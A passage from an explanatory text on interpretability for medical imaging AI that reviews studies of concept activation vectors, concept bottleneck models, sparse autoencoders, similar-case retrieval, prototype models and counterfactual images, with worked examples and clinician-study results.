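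S(x) = (gradient of the diagnosis score at image x) · (concept vector)

The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each number in the embedding rises. For an embedding with only two numbers, a gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a concept direction of (0.8, 0.6) give S = 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. S is positive, so a little more of the concept would raise the score for that diagnosis.

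The TCAV score is the proportion of images with the diagnosis that have a positive value of S. If S is positive for 70 of 100 photographs of severe disease, the TCAV score is 0.7. The score depends only on whether S is positive, so it would still be 0.7 if those 70 values were tiny and the other 30 were large and negative. It also describes the diagnosis as a whole, so a clinician surprised by one patient's prediction would need the value of S for that patient's image.

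Any two sets of images produce some direction, even if the sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, using a different random set for comparison each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

They checked the method on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with printed captions, some of which were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. Heatmaps did much worse. Fifty people studied heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

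### What the vectors found in retinas

Kim and colleagues then examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, the findings doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant finding had a low one. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, another type of aneurysm finding that indicates a higher level.

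The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the unexpected score may help explain why. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. She could not have identified such a specific correction from a heatmap, but TCAV provides no way to make it.

In a later study, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) tested six findings on their own network and found a similar disagreement with a different explanation. Most of the scores agreed with the grading guidelines. For level 4, for example, the top finding was the growth of new blood vessels, which occurs only at that level. For level 2, however, the top finding was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors associate mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the photographs and found these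 vessels in several labelled as level 2, so the network had apparently learned how the labellers graded in practice. A TCAV score can therefore disagree with a textbook because of the model, the labels or the textbook, and somebody has to look at the images to find out which.

### When the direction means something else

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that a concept vector may not represent the concept it is labelled with. They made a dataset of computer-drawn shapes so that they knew which concepts defined each class.

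An analyst has to choose a layer, and the layers can disagree. The concept "cross" influenced the class "solid red squares" positively at one layer and negatively at the next, although a classifier could recognise crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between them has a very unusual form. In practice, complete disagreement was rare. On a scale from 0 (the layers are evenly split) to 1 (they all agree), 5.5% of the results for the drawn shapes were 0, but 23% were 0.5 or lower.

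Concepts that occur together are also hard to separate. In one version of the dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The concept "red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour had nothing to do with the class. The network made no errors on the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not using colour. Instead, the direction for "red" partly represented "triangle". Medical findings often occur together too. If most patients with fluid around the lungs in the example pictures also have an enlarged heart, a single direction may represent both findings.

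A concept's direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. If the examples have stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represents "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Similarly, if an analyst's example scans all show a tumour in the right lung, the vector could represent "tumour in the right lung" rather than tumours in general.

Nicolson and colleagues then tried the method on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using twelve clinical concepts that experts had labelled. With random images as the comparison group, the classifiers for these concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate (chance is 50%). Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison group was images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often the most similar to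 each other, possibly because they shared a comparison group. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores.

The scores looked much the same for both sets of vectors, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. A dermatologist who saw only these scores would probably have concluded that the network reasoned as dermatologists do. This repeats the fatty-liver mistake, which is more tempting when the explanation is in words instead of a heatmap.

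### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design in which the model must use the clinician's concepts to reach its answer. One part of the model scores each named concept from the image. A second part, often very simple, predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Nobody needs to search for the concepts because the developers built them in. A clinician who disagrees with the model about a concept can change its score.

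Suppose the second part of a model estimates the chance of level 4 retinopathy from two concept scores between 0 and 1:

log-odds of level 4 = −2 + 1 × (haemorrhages) + 4 × (new vessels)

For one eye, the first part gives haemorrhages 0.9 and new vessels 0.1. The log-odds are −2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.7, a probability of 33%. An ophthalmologist sees new vessels in the photograph that the model missed and changes 0.1 to 1. The log-odds become 2.9 and the probability 95%. An ophthalmologist who had expected level 4 and was surprised by the 33% can now trace the disagreement to a single finding and check for it in the photograph. This is close to the contrastive explanation described earlier.

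Storås and Sundgaard built such a model with six concepts and reported a real case of this kind. The model graded a level 4 eye as level 3 because it missed the new vessels, and gave the right grade once they corrected that concept. They also compared bottleneck models with the ordinary network they used for TCAV. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones.

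| | Accuracy, four datasets combined | Accuracy, fully labelled dataset | Balanced accuracy, fully labelled dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four concepts | 71.9% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six concepts | 24.8% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Six concepts, every wrong concept corrected | – | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Six concepts, corrected only where the grade was wrong | – | 64.6% | 69.4% |

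The bottleneck models seem much less accurate than the ordinary network on the combined data. About 68% of those photographs show no retinopathy, so a program that always answered "level 0" would nearly match the four-concept model and easily beat the six-concept one. Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from a shortage of concept labels. The ordinary network learned from more than 33,800 photographs that needed only a grade. Only one dataset, with 1,842 photographs, had both grades and all six concepts, and just 49 of its photographs showed new vessels. TCAV needed only 45 photographs with each concept and 45 without it for each comparison. Koh and colleagues, who had concept labels for all their training data, graded arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately with a bottleneck as without one.

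The figures in the last row overstate the gain from corrections because they come from correcting concepts only in photographs that the model had graded wrongly, and an ophthalmologist would not know which those were. Correcting every wrong concept in the test set raised balanced accuracy by three points and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point, or about two photographs. No ophthalmologist used the model. The corrections came from existing annotations, whereas an ophthalmologist would sometimes change a concept that was already right.

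### Leakage

One possible reason that accurate corrections help surprisingly little is leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Storås and Sundgaard did not test this explanation.

A concept score is a decimal, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. The model with four concepts had no concept for new vessels, but its first part might give haemorrhages a score of about 0.91 when they occur alone and about 0.97 when there are new vessels as well. The second part could then learn that any score above 0.95 suggests level 4. An ophthalmologist would read both scores as "haemorrhages present" and would not know that the model was also using them to signal new vessels. If the ophthalmologist then set the score to 1 to confirm the haemorrhages, the model would treat this as evidence of new vessels.

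Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed the 4s and 5s and used a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using the two concept scores. Neither concept applied to any remaining digit, so the scores should have been useless, yet the second model did much better than chance.

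Developers can prevent the most obvious form of leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. However, rounding discards legitimate uncertainty, such as whether a faint mark is a haemorrhage, and tends to lower accuracy. Training the two parts separately also helps, because the first part is then not rewarded for encoding extra information for the second, but the digit experiment shows that leakage can still occur. A leaking concept fails the earlier test for a semantic match because its score varies with things that the clinician's word does not cover.

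Bottleneck models are also limited to the findings that somebody thought to list, and better training would not remove this limit. If a retina contains a useful sign that no ophthalmologist has described, a bottleneck model without leakage cannot use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts without being given a list of them in advance. It is a small extra network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one image. The list is longer because a network seems to store more concepts than its embedding has numbers. Each number then takes part in many concepts, which would explain why a radiologist can't say what any one number measures. A longer list has room for each concept to have its own entry.

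Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the plainest version. If x is the embedding and z the list of feature strengths, then:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt embedding = W₂z + b₁

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are offsets, all learned from data. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the embedding and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Other designs limit the number of features directly with a rule called Top-K, which keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

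Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the offsets, the features' strengths for an image with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0. If K is 1, only the third feature is kept, and 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the embedding exactly. The first two features together could also rebuild it, but their total strength would be 1.4 instead of 1.0, so using the third alone also gives a lower penalty. If the third feature were active mainly in retinas with haemorrhages, someone could name it "haemorrhage".

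In most of this work, a language model proposes a description of each feature, based on the images that activate it most strongly or the accompanying radiology reports. Researchers then give the description and a set of new cases to a language model, and count how often it correctly identifies which cases activate the feature.

### What the autoencoders found

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with chest X-rays in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. A language model named the features and then wrote a report for each new X-ray from the names of its active features. The reports scored 37.2 on a measure of factual accuracy, against 50.4 for MAIRA-2, a much larger system built to write such reports. Abdulaal and colleagues also altered single features and had an image generator draw the result. Adding or removing the "pacemaker" feature added or removed a pacemaker in the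 picture. This is stronger evidence that a feature's name is right than a language model's agreement, because anyone can see whether the right thing changed. But they showed this for only two features.

Renzulli and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on another chest X-ray model. They found 21 distinct names that a language model could use to pick out the right X-rays with at least 70% accuracy, compared with two when they tried to name the numbers in the original embedding. This is a clear improvement, but 21 is a very small fraction of 8,192. The most accurate name, "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema" (82%), combines three findings.

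In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from MAIRA-2. Of 16,384 features, only 288 (1.8%) had names that predicted their activity well, while 7,500 (46%) had names that did worse than random guessing. The features with accurate names covered chest tubes, hardening of the aorta and other things radiologists report. One was for the word "however" when it introduced a possible problem in a report. The language model that chose the names saw only text, because Bouzid and colleagues did not trust it to read X-rays. The names therefore describe what radiologists wrote about the images, which may differ from what MAIRA-2 responded to in them.

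Bouzid and colleagues also tried to control MAIRA-2 by strengthening or weakening one feature while it generated a report. If a feature represents "chest tube", this should change only the report's statements about chest tubes. This worked for some features, but for others the report changed in unrelated ways or did not change at all.

Results for other scans are similar. For mammograms, *Mammo-SAE* (2025) reports that predictions of lumps and suspicious calcium deposits lost less than 2% in AUC when the rebuilt embeddings replaced the originals. Wesp and colleagues, whose CT and MRI networks were described earlier, trained autoencoders on 909,873 images. With ten features per network, they kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC for identifying anatomy and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate the result, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would score 55% on this measure. Ten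 features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's improvement over chance and 61% of DINOv3's. This is still a lot for ten numbers out of more than a thousand, but the task was to recognise normal anatomy in a dataset that excluded cases of disease.

Wesp and colleagues included an untrained network with random weights as a control. An autoencoder could reconstruct this network's embeddings fairly well too, even though they were of little use for recognising anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the autoencoder's features are meaningful.

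The largest study so far is *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Holland and colleagues trained separate Top-K autoencoders (K = 40) on embeddings of the scans, the radiology reports and the laboratory results. They obtained 4,285 features and tested each against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years later. They found that 397 features predicted at least one diagnosis, with 4,463 links in total. In new patients, 69.3% of these links held at the same hospital and 74.3% at a community hospital. Many of the links were familiar, such as signs of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) before liver cancer.

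A feature that predicts a disease may only be picking out older or sicker patients, rather than being an independent warning sign. After Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other features, 26.8% of the links between features and diseases remained. They could make this adjustment because the features had names, whereas nobody can sensibly adjust for an unnamed number in an embedding.

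### Checking the names

Clinicians have checked very few of these names. Abdulaal and colleagues had one radiologist correct 165 sentences from 30 reports by their system and two others. Their system needed 7% fewer edits, but the radiologist judged the finished reports rather than the names, and a language model can write a sensible sentence from a poor name. Holland and colleagues visually inspected the scans behind some of their features. Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to validate the feature names in their paper, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

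In the meantime, language models have done most of the checking. For 100 of the clearest features from each network, Wesp and colleagues asked a model to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. Separate copies of the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so they may make the same mistakes. The wrong options were descriptions of other features, which could make the choice easy. A model could pick "CT of the liver in an elderly man" over "MRI of the knee" even if the first description weren't exactly right.

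Another weakness of the detection tests is that half their cases activate the feature, whereas in a hospital hardly any would. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of every 1,000 X-rays, and that judging by its name correctly classifies 80% of both the active and the inactive cases. The name then fits 8 of the 10 active X-rays, but also 198 of the 990 inactive ones. Only 8 of those 206 X-rays, or about 4%, activate the feature. The name shown beside a prediction would describe that patient's X-ray reasonably well, but a clinician who assumed that the model responds to this finding wherever it occurs would usually be wrong.

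For now, these feature names are best treated as hypotheses, like an untested reading of a heatmap. They are easier to test than a heatmap reading because a feature has a definite strength in every image. In an afternoon, a radiologist could review the 50 cases where a feature is strongest and 50 where it is inactive.

### Patterns without a clinical name

Some features are hard to name even when people look closely. Holland and colleagues found that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the imaging features that predicted later disease. A report might omit a feature for two quite different reasons.

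One feature, I76, predicted pneumonia and sepsis. The scans showed loops of bowel that were badly swollen and full of fluid. Radiologists have words for this, so the gap was in the reports, which had not recorded it consistently.

A more puzzling feature, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 later diagnoses, more than any other feature, across all 11 groups of disease. Most of these links held at the other hospitals, and 52 remained after the adjustment for other factors. I87 tends to be active in patients who have had their gallbladder removed and, to a lesser extent, in those with cirrhosis or a liver transplant, but these conditions did not explain its predictions. Holland and colleagues label it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning one related to the liver and bile ducts, and suggest that the network may have detected a sign of disease that nobody has recognised before.

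A new clinical sign would be an important discovery, but I87 could have a more ordinary explanation. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features mix several findings, and a mixture of unrelated signs of poor health would predict a wide range of diseases without indicating any particular one. Patient selection could also contribute, since everyone in the study had a reason to need an abdominal scan. I87 predicts well at several hospitals, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one scanner, but it could still be a mixture of known signs.

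### Teaching people what a model has found

Pathologists have learned to recognise a sign that came from a model. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from slides of bowel tumours. The standard features that pathologists record, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then used a second network's embeddings to group small patches of the slides by visual similarity. The group most strongly linked to a poor prognosis showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which they named the tumour adipose feature. After seeing examples, people could recognise it in patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

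L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) then tested the feature without the network, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists looked for the feature in slides from 258 patients in Italy and found it in 120. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at about 1.55 times the rate of those without it. The pathologists agreed 90% of the time about whether the feature was widespread.

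This is the most complete example of closing the semantic gap from the model's side. A pathologist can see, name and argue about the feature without a computer, although it began as a group of embeddings. It may be less new than it sounds, because tumour cells in fat have often grown through the bowel wall, which pathologists already regard as a bad sign. The study also does not show that knowing about the feature would improve treatment.

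Chess provides a simpler test because a program can judge whether a move is good. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts, represented as directions in AlphaZero's embeddings that separated its chosen plans from inferior ones. They kept concepts that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

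The grandmasters received no definitions, so experts can apparently pick up part of a concept from examples before anyone has put it into words. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice. Medical concepts would also be harder to teach this way, because a radiologist who studied 50 scans with I87 could not work out why those patients later fell ill, whereas a grandmaster can work out on the board why a move is strong.

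Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new shared words. They assume that models divide up the world differently from people, so describing a model's concept in existing words encourages people to think it matches their own, as happened with the melanoma scores. A new word would avoid suggesting such a match, and should be general enough to use in many cases but specific enough to be informative, as "tumour adipose feature" is.

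They also show that a model can learn new words. They added invented words to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Teaching a model a human concept is easier than learning a concept from the model, because people already knew what they meant by a longer answer and could check whether they got one.

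Most features that models detect may well turn out to be like I76, a familiar finding that somebody forgot to write down. Where a plain description fits, it is better than a new word. The case for a new word is strongest when people can recognise a pattern reliably but no existing term covers it. The tumour adipose feature met that condition once two pathologists could find it on the same slides. I87 does not meet it yet. Until radiologists can pick out those scans by eye, a name for it would refer to a number in a computer rather than something they could look for in a patient.

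## Explaining a prediction with similar cases

A system can explain a pattern without naming it by showing other patients who have it. A system that grades cancer could display past biopsies it treats as similar, with their diagnoses, and let the pathologist judge whether the resemblance matters. This suits clinicians because they already compare patients. According to Cai and colleagues, pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis look for similar images in textbooks and online, and want the closest matches from each competing diagnosis.

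### Similar in what respect?

Similar cases avoid the problem of vocabulary, but a semantic gap remains because networks and clinicians determine similarity differently. A network measures the distance between cases in its embedding space, while a clinician looks at two images and decides for themselves what they have in common.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested how much this matters. They trained one network to tell butterflies from moths and another to tell pneumonia from normal chest X-rays. Both were over 97% accurate. People with no medical training then classified the same images with the help of labelled examples from each class, but without seeing the network's prediction.

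| How the examples were chosen | People's accuracy, butterflies and moths | People's accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in the network's embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest in an embedding also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The accurate networks' nearest neighbours helped no more than random examples for the X-rays, and did harm for the insects. The embedding in the last row came from a network that learned the correct labels and, at the same time, thousands of people's answers about which of two pictures looked more like a third. Radiologists know which resemblances matter, so the accurate networks' neighbours might have confused them less.

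A developer could leave the prediction to the accurate network and have a second model, trained only to imitate human judgements, choose the examples. These would look convincing but have no connection to the prediction. Liu and colleagues call this "persuasion rather than justification". They also measured how well persuasion works by pairing the nearest example from the predicted class with the most distant one from the other class. With examples from the embedding in the last row, people's accuracy on the X-rays rose from 79.1% to 90.0%. Accuracy improved because the predictions were nearly always right, and examples chosen this way would steer people towards the wrong answer whenever a prediction was wrong.

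### SMILY

SMILY, short for "Similar Medical Images Like Yours", is a prototype search tool that Cai and colleagues built at Google in 2019. It converts a tissue image into an embedding of 128 numbers and shows the images with the most similar embeddings, about 15 per page, with their diagnoses. The three pathologists who helped design it wanted to control which similarities counted, and their priorities could change within a case. For example, a pathologist might study the inflammation in a sample and then want the software to ignore it.

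SMILY has three tools for changing the query, none of which alters the network. In the table's invented example, an embedding has only two numbers and the original image is at (2, 1).

| Tool | What the pathologist does | New query |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Crops the image to one gland | The crop's own embedding, say (3, 0) |
| Example | Marks two useful results, at (4, 3) and (6, 1) | Their average, (5, 2) |
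| Concept | Moves the "fused glands" slider to +0.5 | (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 1.4) |

The region tool searches only among crops of a similar size. The example tool ignores the original image, so any irrelevant feature the chosen examples share will affect the next results. The concept tool moves the query along a concept activation vector, which is (0.6, 0.8) in this example. Pathologists labelled 100 images to create these vectors, although 20 labels gave nearly the same directions. Fused glands help distinguish grade 4 prostate cancer from the less severe grade 3, so a pathologist can use the tool's slider to see where a borderline case falls between them.

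All three tools changed the results as intended. Pathologists used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly each set of results showed the desired feature, without knowing which set was which. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with the region tool, from 2.8 to 4.6 with the example tool and from 2.6 to 5.4 with the concept tool.

But the sliders had the same weaknesses as concept vectors. Setting the "fused glands" slider to its maximum sometimes brought up harmless tissue with small dots that resembled extremely fused glands. In early versions, moving the slider the other way sometimes brought up images with no glands, when users expected separate ones. Cai and colleagues dealt with this by using images of the opposite concept as the negative examples.

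### Twelve pathologists and six contested images

Cai and colleagues then compared SMILY with a conventional tool that displayed the most similar images in a ranked grid. Twelve pathologists with 1 to 20 years' experience each assessed six prostate images, three with each tool. Other pathologists had disagreed about each one. Two images were on the border between grades, two had an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained a mix of patterns.

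| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Ranked grid |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust: the tool is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the tool is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY and trusted it more, but they were not significantly more accurate or confident in their diagnoses when using it. With only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The largest difference in the table is for benevolence, roughly whether a tool seems to act in its user's interests. A tool that responds to its user will tend to score well on benevolence whether or not its results are reliable.

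The pathologists also used the tools to investigate surprising results. When SMILY returned many images of a condition they had not considered, they wondered whether the search had gone wrong or they had missed something. One said, "Now I'm questioning myself". They guessed which feature had misled the search, cropped it out and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that feature was probably responsible, and the pathologist could decide whether it mattered medically. Cai and colleagues had not explained the algorithm to the pathologists, but the pathologists could experiment on it.

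These experiments show how the search works, not how a diagnostic model works, because SMILY doesn't make a diagnosis. Testing a prediction the same way would require software that also recalculated the prediction after each crop.

The tools can also encourage confirmation bias. Some participants felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they suspected. But a pathologist who suspects grade 4 and asks for more "fused glands" will get more grade 4 images whatever the patient has, since fused glands are typical of that grade. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the search. Cai and colleagues suggest that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried.

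Later evidence on accuracy is more encouraging. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PathSearch, which represents each slide with one embedding of the whole slide and 16 of its local patterns, so that averaging doesn't obscure small details. Four pathologists diagnosed 50 slides without PathSearch, then again a month later with five retrieved slides for comparison. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% for grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% for finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

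Nobody repeated the slides without PathSearch, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Every pathologist also became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on the lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%, a difference of one slide in 25. This shows that similar cases can reassure a pathologist who is wrong.

### Prototype models

Retrieved cases may have little to do with how a model reached its prediction. Prototype models avoid this problem by calculating the prediction from the comparisons. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

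ProtoPNet divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and computes an embedding for each. During training, it also learns ten prototypes for each bird species. Each prototype starts as a list of numbers that isn't tied to any image, and training then replaces it with the embedding of the nearest patch from a photograph of that species. Each prototype can therefore be displayed as a picture, such as the head of a particular sparrow.

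To classify a new bird, the model finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the distance d between their embeddings into a score:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and 0.31 gives about 1.4. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In one example, a bird's head scored 3.954 against a clay-coloured sparrow prototype and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow prototype, which favoured the clay-coloured sparrow.

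*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based models, gives three reasons why researchers consider them interpretable: the final step is simple, the prediction depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the design, but the third holds only if a person looking at a prototype can see what the model responds to.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues found prototypes that fail this test (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). One shows a patch of green plumage from a spotted catbird, so a person would expect the model to look for green. But the model gave a high similarity score to a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern. The researchers discovered this by altering the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and measuring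 how far the similarity score fell. If changing the hue barely affects the score, the model is not matching colour. A display could report these results beside each prototype, although a radiologist would need properties other than hue, such as the sharpness of a tumour's edge.

A worse problem arises when two images look alike to a person but the model matches them for other reasons, because the person sees nothing odd about the match. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) heavily compressed the training photographs of half the bird species as JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people hardly notice. The resulting model matched compressed test photographs to prototypes in sensible places, such as one bird's head to another's. But when the researchers replaced the test photographs with their uncompressed versions, the similarity scores dropped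 sharply, which showed that the model had been relying partly on the compression marks.

A similar problem could arise in medicine if most of the cancer patients in a set of scans came from one hospital with its own scanner. The system might show a prototype tumour that looks like the patient's, even though much of the similarity score came from the scanner's noise. This would be hard to catch because the radiologist would see a real resemblance between the tumours.

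Hoffmann and colleagues also showed the reverse problem by adding noise too faint to see, which made a model match the prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach with a very high score. The model still identified the species correctly. Deliberate noise of this kind is unlikely in a hospital. A stomach labelled as a head is easy to spot, but few people could spot the equivalent mistake in an ultrasound scan.

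### Ten sonographers and the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype-based model with clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy had progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each assessed the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart: first without the model, then with its prediction, then with its prediction and explanation.

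The researchers adapted ProtoPNet to give an age range, usually about two weeks wide. They also removed its weaker connections, so that four prototypes accounted for an average of 80% of the model's calculation, up from 42%. The explanation highlighted regions of earlier scans and the matching regions of the new one.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With predictions | 15.7 days |
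| With predictions and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The predictions clearly helped. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant and could also have come from practice, since everyone was seeing the images for the third time. On average, the clinicians would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. But age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to choose the right users in advance.

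One of the participants who improved most said that seeing which areas the model was using had increased their trust. Another found that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". A third lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Self-reported trust did not change significantly overall, and any trend was downwards. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

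Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a measure of appropriate reliance. A participant relies on the model if their new estimate is closer to the model's than their unaided estimate was. This reliance is appropriate if the model was more accurate than the unaided estimate. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a sonographer first says 180 and the model's estimate is 195. Moving to 188 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 180 is under-reliance. If the sonographer had first said 202, moving to 198 would count as over-reliance, even though both estimates are off by two days.

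Participants relied on the model appropriately 65.8% of the time with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, which is not a significant difference. This measure doesn't require a threshold for how close an estimate must be to count as correct. But estimates made by eye vary from day to day, so a participant who ignored the model would still move towards it fairly often by chance. A participant who always moved towards the model would be scored as relying on it appropriately for every image on which it was more accurate than they were, which was probably most of them. It is therefore hard to distinguish good judgement from deference with this measure when a model is much better than its users.

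These results may reflect how sonographers work rather than a general problem with showing clinicians past cases. Sonographers usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, for example around the head, and comparing the result with a growth chart. Nobody had trained them to judge age by appearance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between the explanations and the sonographers' usual method lowered some participants' trust, though they did not test the idea. A pathologist who already compares slides might get more from the same kind of explanation.

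### Counterfactual images

The image from a similar case may differ from the patient's in many ways, and the clinician has to guess which differences matter. A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's image, changed just enough to alter the model's prediction. It applies the contrastive approach described earlier to images, for example by showing how a mole would have had to look for the model to call it benign.

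The smallest change to the pixels is often a speckle too faint to see. Most methods therefore use a generative model, an AI that produces pictures, to keep the altered image realistic.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactuals to investigate five melanoma classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, a generative model turned photographs into pairs of near-copies, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of images without knowing how the classifier had labelled them. For each pair, they noted which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they could see.

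Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also used irregular networks of pigment, another recognised sign. But the dermatologists also found differences with no clear medical relevance, including hair and the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. DeGrave told the Allen School, in *More than skin deep* (2024), that the pinkness could come from a photograph's lighting or colour balance.

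The researchers checked this last finding by changing the tint of 20,260 photographs and running the classifiers again. Making the photographs pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, toward benign and those of Scanoma, one of the apps, toward malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This test is much better evidence than an explanation that only looks plausible. A heatmap would probably have missed the effect, because a tint covers the whole picture.

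The method can find only differences that a dermatologist can see and describe. It also cannot separate features that the generative model changes together. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which might mean the classifiers treat dark skin as a sign of melanoma or that they are sensitive to poor lighting. Either would be a serious fault, but they would need different fixes.

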